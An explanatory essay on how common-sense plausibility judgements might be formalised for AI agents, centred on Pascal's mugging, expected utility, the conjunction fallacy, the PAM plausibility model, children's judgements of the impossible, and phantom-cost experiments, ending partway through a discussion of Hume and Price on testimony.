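# Formalising common-sense plausibility judgements for artificial agents

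## An offer people refuse and expected utility accepts

People quickly turn down absurd offers and disbelieve absurd stories, but mostly they cannot name the rule they applied. Some philosophers and AI researchers have tried to write that rule down so that a machine that chooses by calculation could follow it too. A *plausibility criterion* is a stated rule that tells an agent which claims, offers or options to dismiss as implausible. Much of this work goes back to a 2007 blog post about a stranger who asks for five dollars.

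### The mugger and Pascal

In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a man who demands five dollars. The man says that our world is a computer simulation and that, unless he gets the money, he will use magic powers from outside it to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. One arrow means exponentiation, and each further arrow means repeating the operation before it. So 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, 3↑↑↑3 is an exponential tower of that many threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

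The name alludes to Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God a good bet at any probability above zero. Yudkowsky thought the wager was easy to answer because for every god who rewards a belief, one can imagine another who punishes it, and infinite stakes are all the same size, so they cancel. The mugger's stakes are finite and can differ in size, so they need not cancel.

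Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story as a dialogue in which Pascal, the victim, at first reasons sensibly. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to bring Pascal double the wallet's contents tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal refuses, even when the offer rises to ten times the contents. He puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at perhaps 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal still refuses. The wallet holds 10 livres, and he thinks the mugger is much less likely to return with 20,000 livres than with 100, since he doubts the man has that much money. As the promise grows, Pascal's *credence*, the probability he gives to the mugger's claim, falls fast enough to keep the deal a bad one.

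The mugger then claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, with magical powers to grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal's credence in these powers is one in a quadrillion. The mugger next asks how likely it is that he has the powers and will also use them to keep any promise he might make, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶), which fixes his credence before he hears how many happy days the mugger will promise. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days (10¹⁸) for it, which at Pascal's odds has an expected value of 100 happy days. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

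What traps him is a theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing account of instrumental rationality, meaning the choice of means to one's ends. An agent's *utility* for an outcome is a number that stands for how much the agent values it. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability:

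EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

On this theory, a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. Bostrom's Pascal also values each extra happy day as much as the one before, without limit. A ceiling on utility would stop the mugger from raising his offer indefinitely, and some philosophers argue for one. But a ceiling changes what the agent values, and Pascal refused the first offers only because he didn't believe the mugger.

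Russell (2022) continued the story in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*. Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him of a gang that preys on people who share his principles. Its members ask for the victim's utility function and credence, then promise whatever makes utility times credence exceed the value of the wallet. Pascal takes this as good news because he can expect another bargain tomorrow.

### The sum in round numbers

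Suppose the mugger promises to save 10³⁰ lives for five dollars, and an agent has a credence of 10⁻²⁰ that paying will bring this about. That credence is a *prior*: the agent holds it before seeing the evidence in question, such as a demonstration of the powers. The expected number of lives saved is

10⁻²⁰ × 10³⁰ = 10¹⁰,

or ten billion, more than everyone now alive. Five dollars has other uses, of course. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2021) put the cost of buying and delivering a malaria net at about $5, and the cost of saving one life with nets at about $5,500. So the same money, spent on a net, saves roughly 0.001 of a life in expectation. The mugger's offer is better by a factor of about ten trillion. To reverse the verdict the agent would have to hold a credence below 10⁻³³, and the mugger could then promise 10⁵⁰ lives.

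A reader of Yudkowsky's post asked whether the stranger is just as likely to do harm if he gets the money, and another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Even a tiny difference in likelihood is enough for that reply to work. Suppose the credence that paying saves 10³⁰ people and the credence that paying kills as many differ by only one part in a billion. The difference is 10⁻²⁹, so paying five dollars still saves ten lives in expectation. Only an exact balance would make the offer worthless, and Yudkowsky feared that without one, tiny differences would determine everything the agent did.

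The probability of 10⁻²⁰ may be much too high for aiming promise made by a man in an alley. In a sequel, *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) complained that Bostrom's 10¹⁸ was too small to make the point, because he would readily give a random person's claim to rule the simulation a credence below one in 10¹⁸. A complexity prior, which halves for each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis, can easily give credences that low, but it doesn't fall fast enough to offset 3↑↑↑↑3, which takes only a few symbols to write. The problem he had in mind therefore starts with promises far larger than 10³⁰, though the multiplication is the same.

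### Why Yudkowsky worried about machines

Few people who follow this calculation to the end would pay. Yudkowsky expected that he and his readers would laugh and go on planning for the world as it most probably is. But the chip running an AI does not review the code, find it unreasonable and correct it; in his words, "An AI *is* its code." If a philosopher tried the mugging on an AI as a joke, a tiny probability of 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths would override everything else in its calculations, including the fate of the Earth.

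A mind that only weighted outcomes by such a prior would accept whatever answer resulted. He did not accept the answer, so he had to be judging it by something else. It might have been an instinct against exploitation by arguments that anyone could make, a dislike of plans that most probably end in a loss, or a habit of ignoring very small probabilities, but he could not settle on one. If he could "formalize whichever internal criterion was telling me I didn't want this to happen", he wrote, he might have an answer. The reference page *Pascal's mugging* on LessWrong, the forum where much of the later discussion took place, describes the same difficulty: people are not inclined to pay, "but what kind of prior does this imply?"

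Current AI systems are poorly described as code that someone wrote line by line. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares now call them "grown, not crafted", as quoted in a Lawfare article on their argument. A language model trained on human writing might have picked up the laugh from it, though the evidence is mixed.

In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) offered 28 models the St. Petersburg game, a series of coin tosses with an infinite expected payout for which people will pay only a little. At one of two settings, 26 models named a finite price, with a median of $10, much as people do. But when the researchers capped the game at 20 tosses, 26 models bid the new expected value of $21. A person's bid would, if anything, fall, because the cap removes the largest prizes. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*,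 Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) found that newer models tend to be more consistent than older ones because they more often maximise expected value, though Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is an exception. The bets had even odds, and the researchers left tiny probabilities of extreme payoffs for later work. These results don't show how the models would treat the mugger, but a trend towards expected value gives no reason to think Yudkowsky's worry is outdated.

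### A long shot worth taking

Refusing every improbable benefit would be a bad rule, even though it would deal with the mugger. The philosopher Patrick Kaczmarek illustrates this with two cases in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*. In Mugger, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to cast a spell that prevents a quadrillion deaths in an alternate dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In return for your pocket change, she will hand the medicine over if snow falls on Los Angeles at dawn a week from now.

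Snow in Los Angeles is rare, but it is an ordinary kind of event. According to the Associated Press (2019), measurable snow had fallen downtown only twice since records began in 1877, in 1932 and 1949, with a trace on two days in 1962. That is four days in roughly 52,000. Since the snow must also fall at dawn, one in 100,000 seems a fair guess for an average date. With a million children at stake, the warlord's offer then saves ten lives in expectation. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, so the credence in the spell has to be 10⁻¹⁴ for its expected value to match ten lives. An agent that maximises expected utility must therefore treat the offers alike.

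Kaczmarek would refuse the magician in Mugger and play the warlord's game in Moonshot. He thinks many people feel the same, but he has no survey evidence. A few people he spoke to thought it reasonable to refuse both, though even they found it harder to accept a duty to pay the magician than a duty to play the game. The refusal in Mugger is therefore better supported than the acceptance in Moonshot.

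Even with the stipulation, the two cases differ in probability. Kaczmarek treats the two credences as comparable, but on the figures above the snow is a billion times likelier than the spell. Someone who ignored everything below one in a trillion would give both of the popular answers without thinking about magic. The warlord could make an ordinary offer about as improbable as the spell by demanding 46 heads in a row from a fair coin, which has a probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Even if she held the lives of all eight billion people now alive, the offer would be worth about 0.0001 of a life, less than a malaria net. Ordinary offers at such odds are hardly ever worth five dollars, because there are not enough people to save. The worthwhile long shots people know therefore differ from the mugger's offer in probability as well as in kind, and we can't tell from this pair of cases which difference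 people are responding to. Kaczmarek's answer is the difference in kind, because magic, unlike snow, would force us to give up our best understanding of the world.

### Four tests for a criterion

A plausibility criterion that captured what people do in these cases, and that a programmer could use, would have to pass four tests.

1. It refuses the mugger, whatever number he names. Shrinking the credence by some fixed factor won't do, because he can enlarge the promise by the same factor. Russell shows this by having Pascal correct for his own errors in judging tiny probabilities. In one of the models, Pascal should cut an estimate of 10⁻¹² by a factor of 225, which protects him from an offer worth 100 times its price but not from one worth 1,000 times. When his estimate comes out surprisingly low, he should raise it. He ends up planning to turn away the muggers who look most honest and to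 pay the ones who look most dishonest.

2. It still takes worthwhile long shots. Gregory Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, points out that people routinely prevent, mitigate or insure against risks of one in a million. An agent that dismissed such risks would neglect a good deal of ordinary safety work.

3. Strong evidence can move it. The measure of strength here is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A prior of 10⁻²⁰ needs a ratio of about 10²⁰ to reach even odds. That is less forbidding than it sounds, since anyone who watches 67 coin tosses comes to believe in a sequence with a lower prior than that. A prior of one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) is another matter. In Yudkowsky's sequel the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers, and a man with such a prior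 calmly goes on refusing to believe that his five dollars could save a googolplex of people. No sight could persuade him, because the chance that his own neurons had faked it would always be greater. Later he rejects a colleague's simple and well-confirmed equations for dark energy, on the ground that they would let humanity's descendants create a googolplex of people.

4. Its statement does not call on a person's judgement. "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is sound advice for someone who can already tell which claims are extraordinary. A programmer who has to define the word is back at the beginning.

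A rule can easily meet some of these requirements while failing others. "Never give money to strangers" is precise enough to program, and an agent that follows it refuses the mugger, but it also refuses the warlord and would refuse even if the sky were burning. "Ask a sensible person" gets all those cases right but doesn't give the programmer anything to implement.

### Stories, offers and options

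The mugging also combines three things that a criterion may have to judge. One is a story, as when a man in a bar says he comes from the Seventh Dimension and asks for nothing. The listener only has to decide how much to believe him, and a wrong answer does little harm until somebody acts on it.

An offer also involves a price and someone who wants it paid. Bostrom's mugger sets his terms after learning what Pascal values and how much Pascal doubts him, so the size of the promise depends on Pascal's psychology and may have no connection with what the mugger can do. Someone judging an offer can ask what the other party stands to gain by making it.

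The problem can also arise without a mugger, from options the agent thinks of itself. One reader of the 2007 post observed that typing QWERTYUIOP might set off enormous suffering in some world outside ours. The reader assumed that the chances of harm and benefit cancel, but an agent that computes them has no guarantee of that, and there are endlessly many such acts to consider. Yudkowsky later regretted not making it clear that the mugger only illustrated a general problem. For each small probability of affecting a vast number of people, an agent that considers every hypothesis will find a smaller probability of affecting so many more people that it outweighs the first, so the sum of expected utilities never converges.

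The same distinction matters for more ordinary choices. Russell's Arnauld imagines twenty-first-century donors choosing between nets against fever, which they understand well, and a speculative project that would help far more people if it worked. The donors estimate as well as they can how much good they could do, and nobody is naming numbers to exploit them. If they go wrong, the error is in their own estimate of a small probability, which suspicion of strangers would not correct.

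## Implausible, improbable and impossible

People who turn the mugger down may call his story implausible, improbable or impossible. In conversation the words are almost interchangeable, but a programmer has to pick one, because each calls for a different rule.

A *probability* is a number between 0 and 1 that obeys the arithmetic rules for chances. An event is *possible* if it could happen at all, which in the research below usually means it breaks no law of nature. A claim is *plausible* to someone if it fits what that person already knows about how the world works. This is roughly the definition in *A Model of Plausibility*, by the cognitive scientists Connell and Keane (2006).

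Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin 100 times and reads out the results. Every possible sequence has the same probability, 2⁻¹⁰⁰ or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, yet nobody doubts the friend who reads out an ordinary jumble of heads and tails. If the friend reads out 100 heads, the listener suspects a trick, because a two-headed coin would explain the result. Even if only one coin in a million had two heads, a trick would be about 10²⁴ times more probable than luck. No such explanation favours an ordinary jumble, so it is plausible, though betting on that exact sequence beforehand would still be a bad bet.

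Something can also be plausible but impossible, or possible but implausible. In *Denying the possible*, a review of research on children's judgements, Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues (2026) mention the many inventors who have tried to build perpetual motion machines, which are physically impossible, and the people who confidently denied that machines could fly. Some impossible things seem more far-fetched than others. For example, adults and young children agree that a spell to levitate a basketball would be easier than one to levitate a bowling ball.

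### Linda the bank teller

A story can also become more convincing as it becomes less probable. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people respect the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

The rule holds because every case in which A and B are both true is also a case in which B is true.

Their best-known test describes a fictitious woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Respondents ranked eight statements about her present life, including that she is a bank teller, that she is active in the feminist movement, and that she is both. When 88 students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class, 85% put the feminist above the feminist bank teller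 and the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. This ranking is not a mistake, since resemblance need not follow the rules of probability. But most people who ranked the statements by probability also put the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. The respondents included doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) report that 85% chose the feminist bank teller in a version where the only other option was the bank teller.

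One objection to the conjunction fallacy is that people may read "Linda is a bank teller" as "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist". In *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, Collins sets out the reply that Tversky and Kahneman also gave the two statements to separate groups, one seeing a list with "bank teller" and the other a list with "feminist bank teller", so nobody could contrast them. People still ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable, with a mean rank of 3.3 against 4.4 for the bank teller, where 1 means most probable.

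Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people often judge probability by how well a case fits a mental model. People can distinguish fit from probability when the question is about numbers of people. In one group, 65% said that being divorced more than four times was more representative of a Hollywood actress than voting Democratic, but 83% of another group said that more actresses vote Democratic. An agent that used a fit score as its credence would make the Linda mistake, and a mugger could exploit this by adding details that suit his story.

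### A program that rates plausibility

Connell and Keane tried to specify how people measure the fit. In their theory, a scenario is plausible when many separate pieces of knowledge support it, when the explanation connecting its events is simple, and when it can be completed without inventing anything. They implemented the theory in a program, the Plausibility Analysis Model (PAM), which reads two short sentences and returns a rating from 0 to 10.

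One example is "The pack saw the fox. The hounds growled." PAM first replaces words with common synonyms, so that the hounds become dogs, and turns the sentences into the statements see(pack, fox) and growl(dog). It then looks up each verb in a knowledge base that lists the conditions for the verb to apply. Only an animal can see, for instance, and a pack contains dogs, which are animals. The dogs could meet the conditions for growling in several ways. They may be growling at the fox because they are hunting it, since dogs are predators and foxes are prey. They may be in pain, or growling at some other creature that the sentences don't mention. PAM records each way as a *path*, and marks a path as hypothetical if it assumes something unmentioned, like the other creature.

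The paths represent the scenario's *concept-coherence*, or how well its events fit together given prior knowledge. PAM calculates a rating from three values: the number of paths, the average number of conditions per path, and the number of paths that are not hypothetical. The rating rises towards 10 as the number of paths increases, and falls as the paths get longer or depend on more assumptions. Four paths with an average of three conditions each, none hypothetical, give a rating of 7.1. Three such paths give 6.5, or 6.1 if one is hypothetical.

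An earlier version, which Connell and Keane describe in *The Knowledge-Fitting Theory of Plausibility*, also adjusted the rating for *word-coherence*, meaning how far the words in the two sentences tend to appear in similar contexts. It used a statistical model of English to find the 50 words closest to each sentence, then counted the different words in the combined list. The count ranges from 50, when the two lists are identical, to 100, when they don't overlap. A higher count raised the rating slightly, on the theory that sentences further apart bring more knowledge to mind. People did accept "The hounds snarled" faster than "The hounds growled", which is closer to the fox sentence. But Connell and Keane (2004) found no reliable effect of word-coherence on ratings, and the 2006 model omits it.

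To test that model, they compared its ratings for 60 sentence pairs with the average ratings people gave. The correlation was 0.776, which means that PAM accounts for about 60% of the variation. The earlier version had reached 0.788, also on 60 pairs. Four of the later pairs begin with "The waitress dropped the cup":

| Second sentence | Paths | Conditions per path | Non-hypothetical paths | PAM's rating | People's rating |
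|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cup smashed. | 11 | 3.6 | 2 | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| The cup was delicate. | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| The cup glistened. | 2 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| The cup floated. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Both PAM and people gave the highest ratings to pairs in which the first event would cause the second. PAM rated these pairs highly because its knowledge base contains nearly 11 paths connecting them on average, compared with about two or fewer for the other kinds of pair, and not because it has a rule that favours causes. Connell and Keane wrote the entries without consulting the test sentences, so they did not get this result by fitting the knowledge to the answers.

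PAM can't tell an event that its knowledge rules out from one that nobody thought to include. It found no path for the floating cup, but a person can picture the cup landing in a full sink, which may be why people gave the pair 2.0. PAM can also repeat the Linda mistake. To connect a bottle falling from a shelf with the bottle melting, PAM has to assume that it fell into something hot, such as a furnace. If the story mentions the furnace, the path is no longer hypothetical and the rating goes up, even though a fall into a furnace can't be more probable than a fall.

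People find an unlikely pair of events more plausible after explaining how one led to the other. In *Making the Implausible Plausible*, Connell shuffled ordinary causes and effects into pairs such as "The teacher misspelled a word. The vase smashed." Students who simply judged the pairs accepted 31% of them as plausible, while students who first had to write down why the second event happened accepted 65%. The second group had only thought of a way the vase could have broken, perhaps because the teacher stepped back and bumped into it, without learning anything new about it. When other students rated the same pairs out of 10, asking for an explanation raised the average only from 3.5 to 5.2, so the pairs became passable but not convincing. Even this increase is a problem for an agent that can easily invent explanations.

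### Children who call the improbable impossible

Plausibility comes in degrees, but people also judge some events to be impossible, and young children do so surprisingly often. In *Improbable or impossible?*, the psychologists Shtulman and Carey (2007) asked 48 children aged 4 to 8 and 16 adults whether certain events could occur in real life. Some events were ordinary, like eating an apple. Others were impossible, like walking through a brick wall or turning applesauce back into an apple. The rest were improbable but possible, like having a pet zebra, drinking onion juice or growing a beard down to one's toes.

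Children of all ages agreed with adults about the ordinary and the impossible events. But the 4- to 6-year-olds mostly said that the improbable events could not happen either, and even the 8-year-olds accepted far fewer of them than adults did. Low probability alone was not the obstacle, since children who saw a bag with ten blue marbles and one red one generally understood that someone drawing without looking could get the red one.

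Shtulman and Carey proposed that children judge whether an event is possible by trying to imagine circumstances that would bring it about. A child who can't think how anyone would get onion juice wrongly concludes that nobody could drink it. Adults may instead ask whether any law or fact would prevent the event, and accept it as possible if none would. In support of this, older children and adults tend to explain why an event is impossible by naming what would prevent it, whereas younger children often just repeat that it can't happen.

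Many researchers have since replicated the main finding, including with children in China and Iran, but they dispute the explanation. Goulding and colleagues describe a study in which 6- and 7-year-olds had to explain how improbable events could happen. The children could do this, suggesting for instance that someone could get a peacock from a pet shop, but they still denied that anyone could have a pet peacock. This suggests that imagining how an event could happen is not enough to make children judge it possible.

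A rival explanation is that children look for a precedent. Goulding and Friedman, in *Children affirm the possibility of improbable events*, told 120 children aged 4 to 6 either ordinary or improbable facts and then asked about a related improbable event. A child who has heard of a pet elephant is more likely to accept a pet zebra. Explaining how a juicer works made children accept cauliflower juice only when the example was pickle juice rather than apple juice. Precedent may guide adults as well. Most people agree that someone could live to 120 but not to 200. Few know any biology that would settle the matter, but they do know of people who have lived a little past 100.

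Neither explanation accounts for children's mistaken belief that people cannot break rules. Many young children deny that anyone could lie to a parent or wear pyjamas to school, although some of them have surely done such things. Adults are also more likely to call immoral acts impossible when they have to answer quickly. This suggests that "can't happen" and "mustn't happen" are partly the same judgement, but that overlap can't fully explain the errors either, because children call improbable events impossible more often than forbidden ones. Goulding and colleagues conclude that no single account captures all the results.

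Even younger children may be able to distinguish the improbable from the impossible when they can see the evidence. In *Young children distinguish the impossible from the merely improbable*, Stahl and Feigenson (2024) compared how 335 two- and three-year-olds learned from nearly identical improbable and impossible events. In the seemingly impossible event, a toy came out of a machine that appeared to hold none of its kind. WBHM reported in *Impossible, you say?* that the toddlers stared and usually remembered the toy's made-up name. The mugger's victim has no such visible evidence and must rely on the mugger's word, which is closer to the situation in which older children make mistakes.

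### Judging a story step by step

Most of these experiments concern one event or a pair of sentences, whereas a mugger or a salesman tells a longer story. In *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*, Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023) examined 23 written cases in which people tried to explain something complicated, such as an air crash or the workings of a Go-playing program. On their model, a surprise leads a person to build a story from a starting state to the outcome, imagining at each transition how the next state follows from the causes at work. If it follows easily, the person moves on. Otherwise there is a gap, which the person feels as mental strain and tries to close by looking for more information, questioning the data or adding an assumption. The person drops the story and tries another when the strain becomes too great, and stops searching when every step seems to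 make sense.

The story that needs less explaining away can still be wrong. In 1988 the captain of the American warship USS Vincennes had to decide whether an approaching aircraft was an airliner or a military plane about to attack. Each story conflicted with some of the data, but he found more to explain away in the airliner story, so he rejected it and shot down the aircraft, which was an Iranian airliner.

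The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows what can happen when someone doesn't consider the correct explanation at all. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. On the interpretation Klein and colleagues favour, the pilot at the controls believed the aircraft's software made a stall impossible, and he kept climbing steeply. A stall warning sounded, then stopped because the plane had become too slow to trigger it. When the other pilot correctly lowered the nose, the plane gained speed and the warning came back. Someone who thinks a stall is impossible can't make sense of that sequence. The plane stalled and fell into the ocean with 228 people aboard.

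The evidence for the model is thin. Gary Klein, one of its authors, read all the cases himself, imagining himself as the person trying to understand what was going on. The cases were a convenience sample, and nobody compared the model's predictions with a rival model's. The model does describe something that PAM leaves out. PAM counts the ways a scenario could have come about but doesn't measure how much contrary evidence each would have to explain away.

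### What a programmer would still have to supply

PAM is already a program, so it is the easiest of these accounts to test on the mugger's claim. If its knowledge base has no entry for magic powers from outside the world, it will find no path from five dollars to the rescue of 3↑↑↑↑3 people. An agent that dismissed every claim with a rating near zero would refuse, and a larger number would not help the mugger, because numbers don't affect the score. But if the entry for "promise" records that people who promise things often deliver them, PAM would find a good path. The verdict depends on how somebody wrote the entry, and that person already needed to know which promises to take seriously. A programmer today might take the knowledge from a language model instead of writing it by hand, but would need to know how well the model had learned it.

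PAM also can't perform the other tests on its own. It rates "The woman tossed the coin. The coin landed heads" without accounting for how often this happens, so it can't distinguish one head from the 46 in a row that would make the warlord's offer worthless. An agent would have to estimate probabilities separately. PAM also has no procedure for changing its knowledge base. If the mugger tore open the sky, someone would have to edit the entry for "sky" before PAM could rate his story higher.

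A programmer could implement Shtulman and Carey's proposal by having an agent search for a way the event could happen and call the event impossible if it finds none. The answer then depends on how well the agent searches. A four-year-old can't find a way to get onion juice, while a system that invents explanations fluently may find a way for almost anything to happen. The mugger supplies an explanation himself, since a being outside a simulation could presumably do what he describes. Asking what would prevent the event doesn't rule out his claim either, because the laws of physics we know describe the world he claims to control.

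A rule of precedent would need a record of past events and a measure of similarity between events. The mugger's offer resembles promises of money, which people often keep, but also claims to magic powers, which have a very poor track record. The second comparison is obviously the right one, but a programmer would have to state why. The experiments with zebras and elephants don't establish what makes two events similar enough for one to serve as a precedent for the other.

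Klein and colleagues leave the most unstated. They assume that each person has a "causal repertoire", the causes that come to mind for a given kind of event, but do not list these causes. They treat strain as a feeling and do not quantify it in the 23 cases. Some philosophers have tried to define abnormality formally, as the amount of explanation a possibility would need, without appealing to this feeling. To use the transition model as it stands, a programmer would have to decide how much strain each gap should cause and how much is enough to abandon a story.

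## Why an offer counts as evidence about the person making it

Connell and Keane's program would give a story the same rating no matter who told it. But an offer comes from someone who wants it accepted, and people take that into account, sometimes even refusing free money.

### Cookies, wages and air fares

Standard economics assumes that anyone who accepts an offer would also accept it with more money attached. Vonasch, Mofradidoost and Gray (2024), in *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs*, looked for offers where the extra money put people off. They ran ten experiments with 4,205 people in the United States and Iran.

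In the first experiment, a student with a box of chocolate-chip cookies approached people sitting alone on a university campus. He told them he had some left over and offered each person either a free cookie or $2 to eat one. About 41% took a free cookie, but only 23% took one when he offered to pay. Many who refused told him afterwards they thought something was wrong with the cookies. According to RNZ's *Too good to be true?*, people suspected poison or spit, or expected to owe him a favour.

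A *phantom cost* is a hidden drawback that people infer from an offer that is too generous to explain. Vonasch and colleagues expect people to infer one when they assume the other party is self-interested, the offer seems to go against that party's interests, and nothing obvious explains why they would make it. Generosity towards one's mother raises no suspicion because the reason is obvious.

Higher pay still attracts people, even when it also makes them suspicious. In one experiment, 898 people imagined that they were construction workers who normally earned $15 an hour, and read an advertisement offering anything from $5 to $960 an hour. Their average willingness to take the job, on a scale from −10 to 10, rose with the wage up to $35 and then fell. It was 4.1 at $15 and only 0.6 at $960. People suspected that the high offers meant a misprint, a scam, a site in a war zone or illegal work.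 In Iran, where a cleaner normally earned 5,000 toman an hour (about $1.19), willingness peaked at twice that wage and had fallen by the time the offer reached 100,000 toman. That was only about $24, which few American cleaners would find suspicious. People were comparing the offer with the local norm, which a rule based only on the size of the number would miss.

Even an unflattering explanation can reduce the suspicion that an unusually generous offer raises. People choosing among three flights in Indonesia were much less willing to take the cheapest when it cost $15 than when it cost $205, although the other two cost more than $230 in both cases. They were more willing to take the $15 flight if they were told that the airline had small, uncomfortable seats, because they no longer imagined something worse, such as frequent crashes. In another scenario, a woman in a park offers $20 to anyone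 who walks down a certain path. People were more willing to go if she said she was on a game show and would win if they did. They had no evidence that this was true, and a swindler could have told them the same thing.

Young (2024) points out in *Overly good deals put us off* that most of the evidence comes from what people said they would do in imaginary and sometimes extreme situations. Only the cookie study recorded actual choices. Interest also fell gradually, with no point at which everyone refused. Nearly a quarter of the people on campus took the paid cookie, and the average response to $960 an hour was still slightly favourable. When the construction wage rose from $15 to $22, distrustful people suspected more hidden drawbacks, but the change among trusting people was too small to be statistically reliable.

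### Offers from robots

Vonasch and colleagues thought that people might be less suspicious of a robot because they may not see it as having its own interests. Later experiments only partly support this. In *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents*, Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine a human or a robot selling a car at a discount of about 5% or about 85%. Describing the seller as autonomous made people more suspicious of the seller and the seller's manager, but not of the car.

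Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, varied what the robot looked like. Their 664 American participants imagined looking for a parking space in an unfamiliar area when someone called out and offered them one. A picture showed the speaker as one of five robots, the most lifelike being an android copy of the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, or as Ishiguro himself. For half the participants, the speaker also promised $10 for parking there.

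On a seven-point scale, the average suspicion was 3.1 without the money and 4.6 with it. People suspected Ishiguro most, then his android copy, and the four less human-like robots least. But the $10 raised suspicion by about the same amount whoever offered it, with no reliable difference between the man and the machines. The money also changed how people explained a robot's behaviour. More of them mentioned what the robot wanted or intended when it added $10, whereas they were more likely to say it was doing its job, following its programming or malfunctioning when it offered only the space.

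The researchers predicted that people who saw more human qualities in the speaker would be more suspicious. Overall, these people were less suspicious, apparently because the questionnaire counted warmth and trustworthiness as human qualities. Participants filled it in after reading the offer, so their suspicion may have lowered the ratings rather than the other way round. Either way, people look for a motive behind excessive generosity even when the speaker is a machine.

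### From suspicion to odds

Bayes' rule describes this kind of inference. Let H be a hypothesis, such as "this airline is dangerous", and let E be the evidence, such as a $15 fare. Then

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The left side is the *posterior odds*, the odds on H given the evidence. They equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

Suppose one airline in 100 is dangerous, and a dangerous airline is 50 times as likely as a safe one to charge $15. A $15 fare then raises the odds that the airline is dangerous from 1:99 to 50:99, or about one chance in three. If the traveller learns that the seats are cramped, that could explain how a safe airline can charge so little. The likelihood ratio might then fall from 50 to 2, which lowers the chance of danger to about one in 50. People who prefer the airline with cramped seats may therefore be making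 a sensible inference.

The same rule applies to what people say. Suppose a friend invites someone to dinner and says it will be turkey. On an ordinary night the chance of turkey might be one in 100. If it is turkey, the friend would say so nine times out of ten. If it isn't, the friend would have to be joking or mistaken and also pick turkey out of all possible dishes, so the chance of hearing "turkey" might be one in 1,000. The likelihood ratio is 900, so the posterior odds are 900 to 99, and the guest's credence in turkey rises from 1% to about 90%.

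Suppose a stranger asks for $100 and promises to bring $1 million tomorrow. Perhaps one stranger in ten million is able and willing to give a passer-by that much. Such people hardly need $100 first, so say one in 100 of them would ask for it. Among all other strangers, say one in 1,000 would try this as a swindle. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the offer counts in favour of the promise, but it only raises the odds from one in ten million to one in a million, which makes the promise worth about $1.

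Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, argue that the mugger's words are evidence against the powers he claims. A being who could grant quadrillions of happy days would have little use for a wallet, but an ordinary swindler would want one. The likelihood ratio is therefore below one, and Pascal should believe in the powers less after hearing the mugger than he did before. Bostrom's mugger, by contrast, tells Pascal that his word must be at least weak evidence in his favour.

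Hiller and Hasan are probably right about this, but their point does not justify keeping the wallet. The mugger can make up for any fixed discount by promising more, so refusing every offer would require the likelihood ratio to keep falling as the number grew. A swindler can easily name any number, but so can a being with unlimited powers, so it is hard to see why larger numbers should be increasingly strong evidence that the mugger is a swindler. Suspicion of the speaker alone therefore fails the first test, which is to refuse the offer whatever number the mugger names.

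It also has trouble with worthwhile long shots. A lottery is no problem, since anyone can see why the organisers sell tickets. But Kaczmarek's warlord offers medicine for millions of children if she is given some pocket change and it snows, and she doesn't explain why. A person who met her would suspect a trick. The example works only because the reader assumes the warlord will keep her word.

The rule is easy to program, but somebody has to supply the probabilities. A programmer could estimate them from past cases for dinner invitations and job advertisements, but not for Operators of the Seventh Dimension asking for wallets, because there are no records of how often that happens.

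### Miracles, lotteries and telepathy

The philosopher David Hume discussed a similar problem in his essay "Of Miracles" (1748). He held that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. In the terms of Bayes' rule, someone who hears a report should believe it when

P(event) × P(report | event) > P(no event) × P(report | no event)

Hume thought that the uniform experience behind the laws of nature made any miracle extremely improbable. People often lie and make mistakes, so a false report is much more likely. In his view, no report of a religious miracle had come close to being more likely true than false.

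Richard Price, the minister who published Bayes' theorem after Thomas Bayes died, replied in 1767 that people believe very improbable reports every day. Newspapers report many particular events that would have seemed very unlikely beforehand, and readers rightly believe these reports even though reporters make mistakes.

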